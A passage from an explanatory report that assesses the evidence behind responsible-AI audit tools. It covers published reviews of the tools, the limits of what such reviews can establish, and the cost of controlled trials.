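Kuehnert and colleagues did not record how many of the 226 tools use AI. At least one of them, PyRIT, does.

### 390 audit tools and the people who use them

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for auditing AI systems and interviewed 35 people who do or support such audits. Besides academic papers, they looked in news articles, government reports, law firms' publications and court files. They began with 148 tools in August 2022, then searched Google and GitHub, a site for sharing software, for the kinds of tools they had found few of. This added 181 tools by October, and another 61 followed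 by September 2023.

The review sorted the tools by stage of the audit. In the paper's text, 184 tools help auditors set or manage standards and 116 analyse a system's performance, but only 43 help to discover harms and two help to communicate the results. The paper's summary table gives slightly higher numbers for most stages. The researchers also labelled each tool by licence, maker, intended user and format, but not by whether anyone had validated it, so the review doesn't show what share of the tools has been validated.

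They also did not label which tools use AI. Only 8% of the tools for standards include any code or data, so about 170 of the 390 tools are presumably documents with no AI in them.

In the interviews, an auditor at a start-up was "still not convinced of the validity" of some methods for monitoring and validating AI systems. Other interviewees wanted developers to publish their methods so that people could inspect and reproduce them. Such checks are often impossible for tools that explain a model's decisions, since 42% of them were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools.

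Popular tools still need such checks. The most popular performance-analysis tool on GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. For the job-ranking program, it could estimate how much a career break lowered an applicant's score. But Ojewale and colleagues cite research showing that SHAP's numbers are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a decision was fair or what the applicant could do about it.

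Official endorsement is also weak evidence that a tool works. Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon reviewed the tools that governments around the world use to govern AI in *Risky Analysis* (2023), a report for the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum. Ojewale and colleagues cite it as finding that official guidance often suggests explanation tools such as SHAP. Kuehnert and colleagues cite it as saying that people lack information about when a given tool is appropriate, and that toolmakers should follow a quality assurance process. Such a process would help most with tools that governments recommend, because a company that follows official advice has little reason to look for its own evidence that a tool works.

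### Two controlled experiments in 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, that involved people who work on AI in industry. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, started from 45 papers they already knew, searched computing databases and journals in other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They excluded papers that test a tool without human participants, and they counted studies rather than tools, so the review doesn't report what share of tools have been validated or how many use AI.

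Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to find out why an engineer ignores a checklist, but they can't show whether the checklist would have prevented a harm.

Deng and colleagues conclude that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines, but that practitioners still lack training, tools suited to their products and support from their organisations. Deng and colleagues want researchers to study tools inside organisations over long periods. The evidence comes largely from a few countries, since 130 studies included participants from the United States and only nine included participants from Asia.

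### What a finished review can establish

A review can establish from a single document that a tool exists, or existed when the document was written, provided the reviewers read closely enough to know that it describes a tool. They don't always do so, as the literature review listed among the validated tools shows. Berman and colleagues had to drop five tools that were obsolete or no longer online.

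If the reviewers have removed duplicates, the number of tools they found is also a minimum for the number that exist. This minimum depends on what they count as a tool. Ojewale and colleagues include 75 statements of principle and similar documents, while Kuehnert and colleagues exclude anything so general. Adding the two totals to get 616 would count some tools twice, because Kuehnert and colleagues took tools from Ojewale and colleagues' paper. For the same reason, the overlap between the two reviews is not evidence that either search was thorough.

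With more caution, a review can describe how reported work is distributed. Of the 82 validated tools in Kuehnert and colleagues' review, 78% address the work of developers and about 10% address affected communities. This imbalance fits with the audit survey, which found few tools for discovering harms. But the team relied on academic search engines and kept only the top results. It could have missed, for example, a tenants' group's guide to challenging a landlord's screening software, which would probably be on the group's own website. Communities may therefore have more tools than those that reach the literature.

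The firmest conclusions are about what evidence has been published, because anyone can check them by reading the publications. Berman and colleagues, for example, report that four of 37 publications discuss effectiveness. A company could learn from this, before paying for or relying on one of the 27 tools, that their developers have published almost nothing about whether the tools change AI systems.

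### What it cannot establish

No review can show that it has found every tool, because every search string misses some records and new tools keep appearing. The delay between search and publication makes this worse. Berman and colleagues published about 13 months after their search ended. Deng and colleagues published a year after theirs, and Petri, LITMUS and RiskLens all came out during that year. The studies in a review are older than its search date. If a paper takes nine months to get through peer review and the review appears a year after its last search, the newest experiment in it is 21 months old.

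The study count for the last year in such a review can also be misleading. Deng and colleagues found 49 studies from 2024 and 21 from the first eight months of 2025. Interest may have fallen, but conferences later in the year had yet to publish their papers, and databases take time to add new ones.

A review of usability studies can't show that a tool reduces harm, however many studies it includes. Even fifty studies in which people liked a template would support only the first step or two of the theory of change. An untested tool may still work very well, so the lack of a published effectiveness study doesn't show that it fails.

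Even a review of effectiveness studies could be too favourable if developers publish only their successes. Suppose 20 teams each test a useless tool, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. On average, one team will find a benefit, and if only that team publishes, the literature will consist of one successful trial.

Reviewers also have to rely on indirect signs to guess how widely people use a tool. Berman and colleagues found no public usage figures, such as monthly users, so they looked at citations, copies of the code on GitHub and reports of adoption. They found no evidence of use for seven of the 27 tools. Popularity on GitHub can also overstate how much a tool is used for auditing. One of the most popular entries in the audit survey is Selenium, a general program for controlling a web browser, and most of its users have probably never audited an AI system.

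Reviewers know least about closed commercial products. Berman and colleagues excluded two tools available only under a commercial licence, and Kuehnert and colleagues excluded any available only on special request. The audit survey includes proprietary tools, but only those advertised or listed publicly, and advertisements are a poor source of error rates. A vendor may have tested its product thoroughly and kept the results private. A buyer could get better evidence by trying the product on a system with a known fault. For instance, the company with the job-ranking program could check whether a commercial tool finds the career-break penalty that the company has already found using paired CVs.

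### What better evidence would cost

One remedy is to search the grey literature and score the results for quality. The audit survey shows that a wide search finds many tools that academic databases would miss. But scoring can exclude a whole type of source. In the earlier search behind the question bank, only grey literature passed the quality thresholds. To learn whether tools work, reviewers should score each source on who ran the test, what they compared the tool with, what they measured and whether they reported failures.

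Most product pages would score close to zero on such criteria, so reviewers would read a lot to find a few useful results, and they would still see only what vendors chose to publish. Two people spending an hour each on all 390 audit tools would need 780 hours in total, or nearly 20 weeks of full-time work for one person.

Regular updates would reduce the delay. Ojewale and colleagues put their collection online as a database to which readers can contribute. This takes little work, although the people most likely to add a tool are those who made it. Someone also has to recheck the old entries, because a test of one version of a tool may not apply to the next. At 15 minutes each, rechecking 390 tools once a year would take almost 100 hours, not counting the search for new ones. Updating is worthwhile in a field that changes this fast, but hardly any effectiveness studies exist, and updating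 only helps readers find them sooner.

Trials with a control group would produce the missing evidence, and they cost the most. Suppose 10% of teams would fix a serious fault without a tool and 20% would fix it with one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

teams in each group. With five people per team and sessions of an hour and three quarters, as in the workshops on AI help, 392 teams would spend about 3,400 hours in the sessions alone. Those workshops compared ten teams. The researchers would then have to follow all 392 for months to see what they changed.

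A trial can be much smaller if the expected effect is large. Researchers could give every team the same program with a planted penalty for career breaks and count the teams that find it. If 20% would find it without the tool and 60% with it, 20 teams per group would be enough. But this would test efficacy, meaning whether the tool works under controlled conditions, since real teams have deadlines and aren't told to look for a fault. Berman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. A controlled task makes it easier to attribute a result to the tool, while a long study across several workplaces gives better evidence about ordinary use but leaves many other possible causes.

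Trials inside companies have further difficulties, because people in the control group may hear about the tool from colleagues or move to a team that has it, and the tool may change before the trial ends. If a company won't assign teams at random, researchers can compare changes over time in offices with and without the tool, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of projects that fix a serious fault rises from 10% to 25% in offices with the tool and from 10% to 18% in the others. The estimated effect is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. This method is cheaper than a randomised trial, but it assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the tool, which is doubtful if the keenest offices adopted it first.

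Few research groups could pay for such studies alone. Berman and colleagues point to the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government project that collects evaluations of teaching methods and judges them by common standards. A similar project for responsible AI tools would need long-term funding and agreement on what to measure. They also cite critics in education who say that a narrow focus on one measure can reward skill at taking tests instead of learning. For example, if a clearinghouse ranked risk tools by the number of harms that teams list, developers could improve their ranking by making the lists longer.
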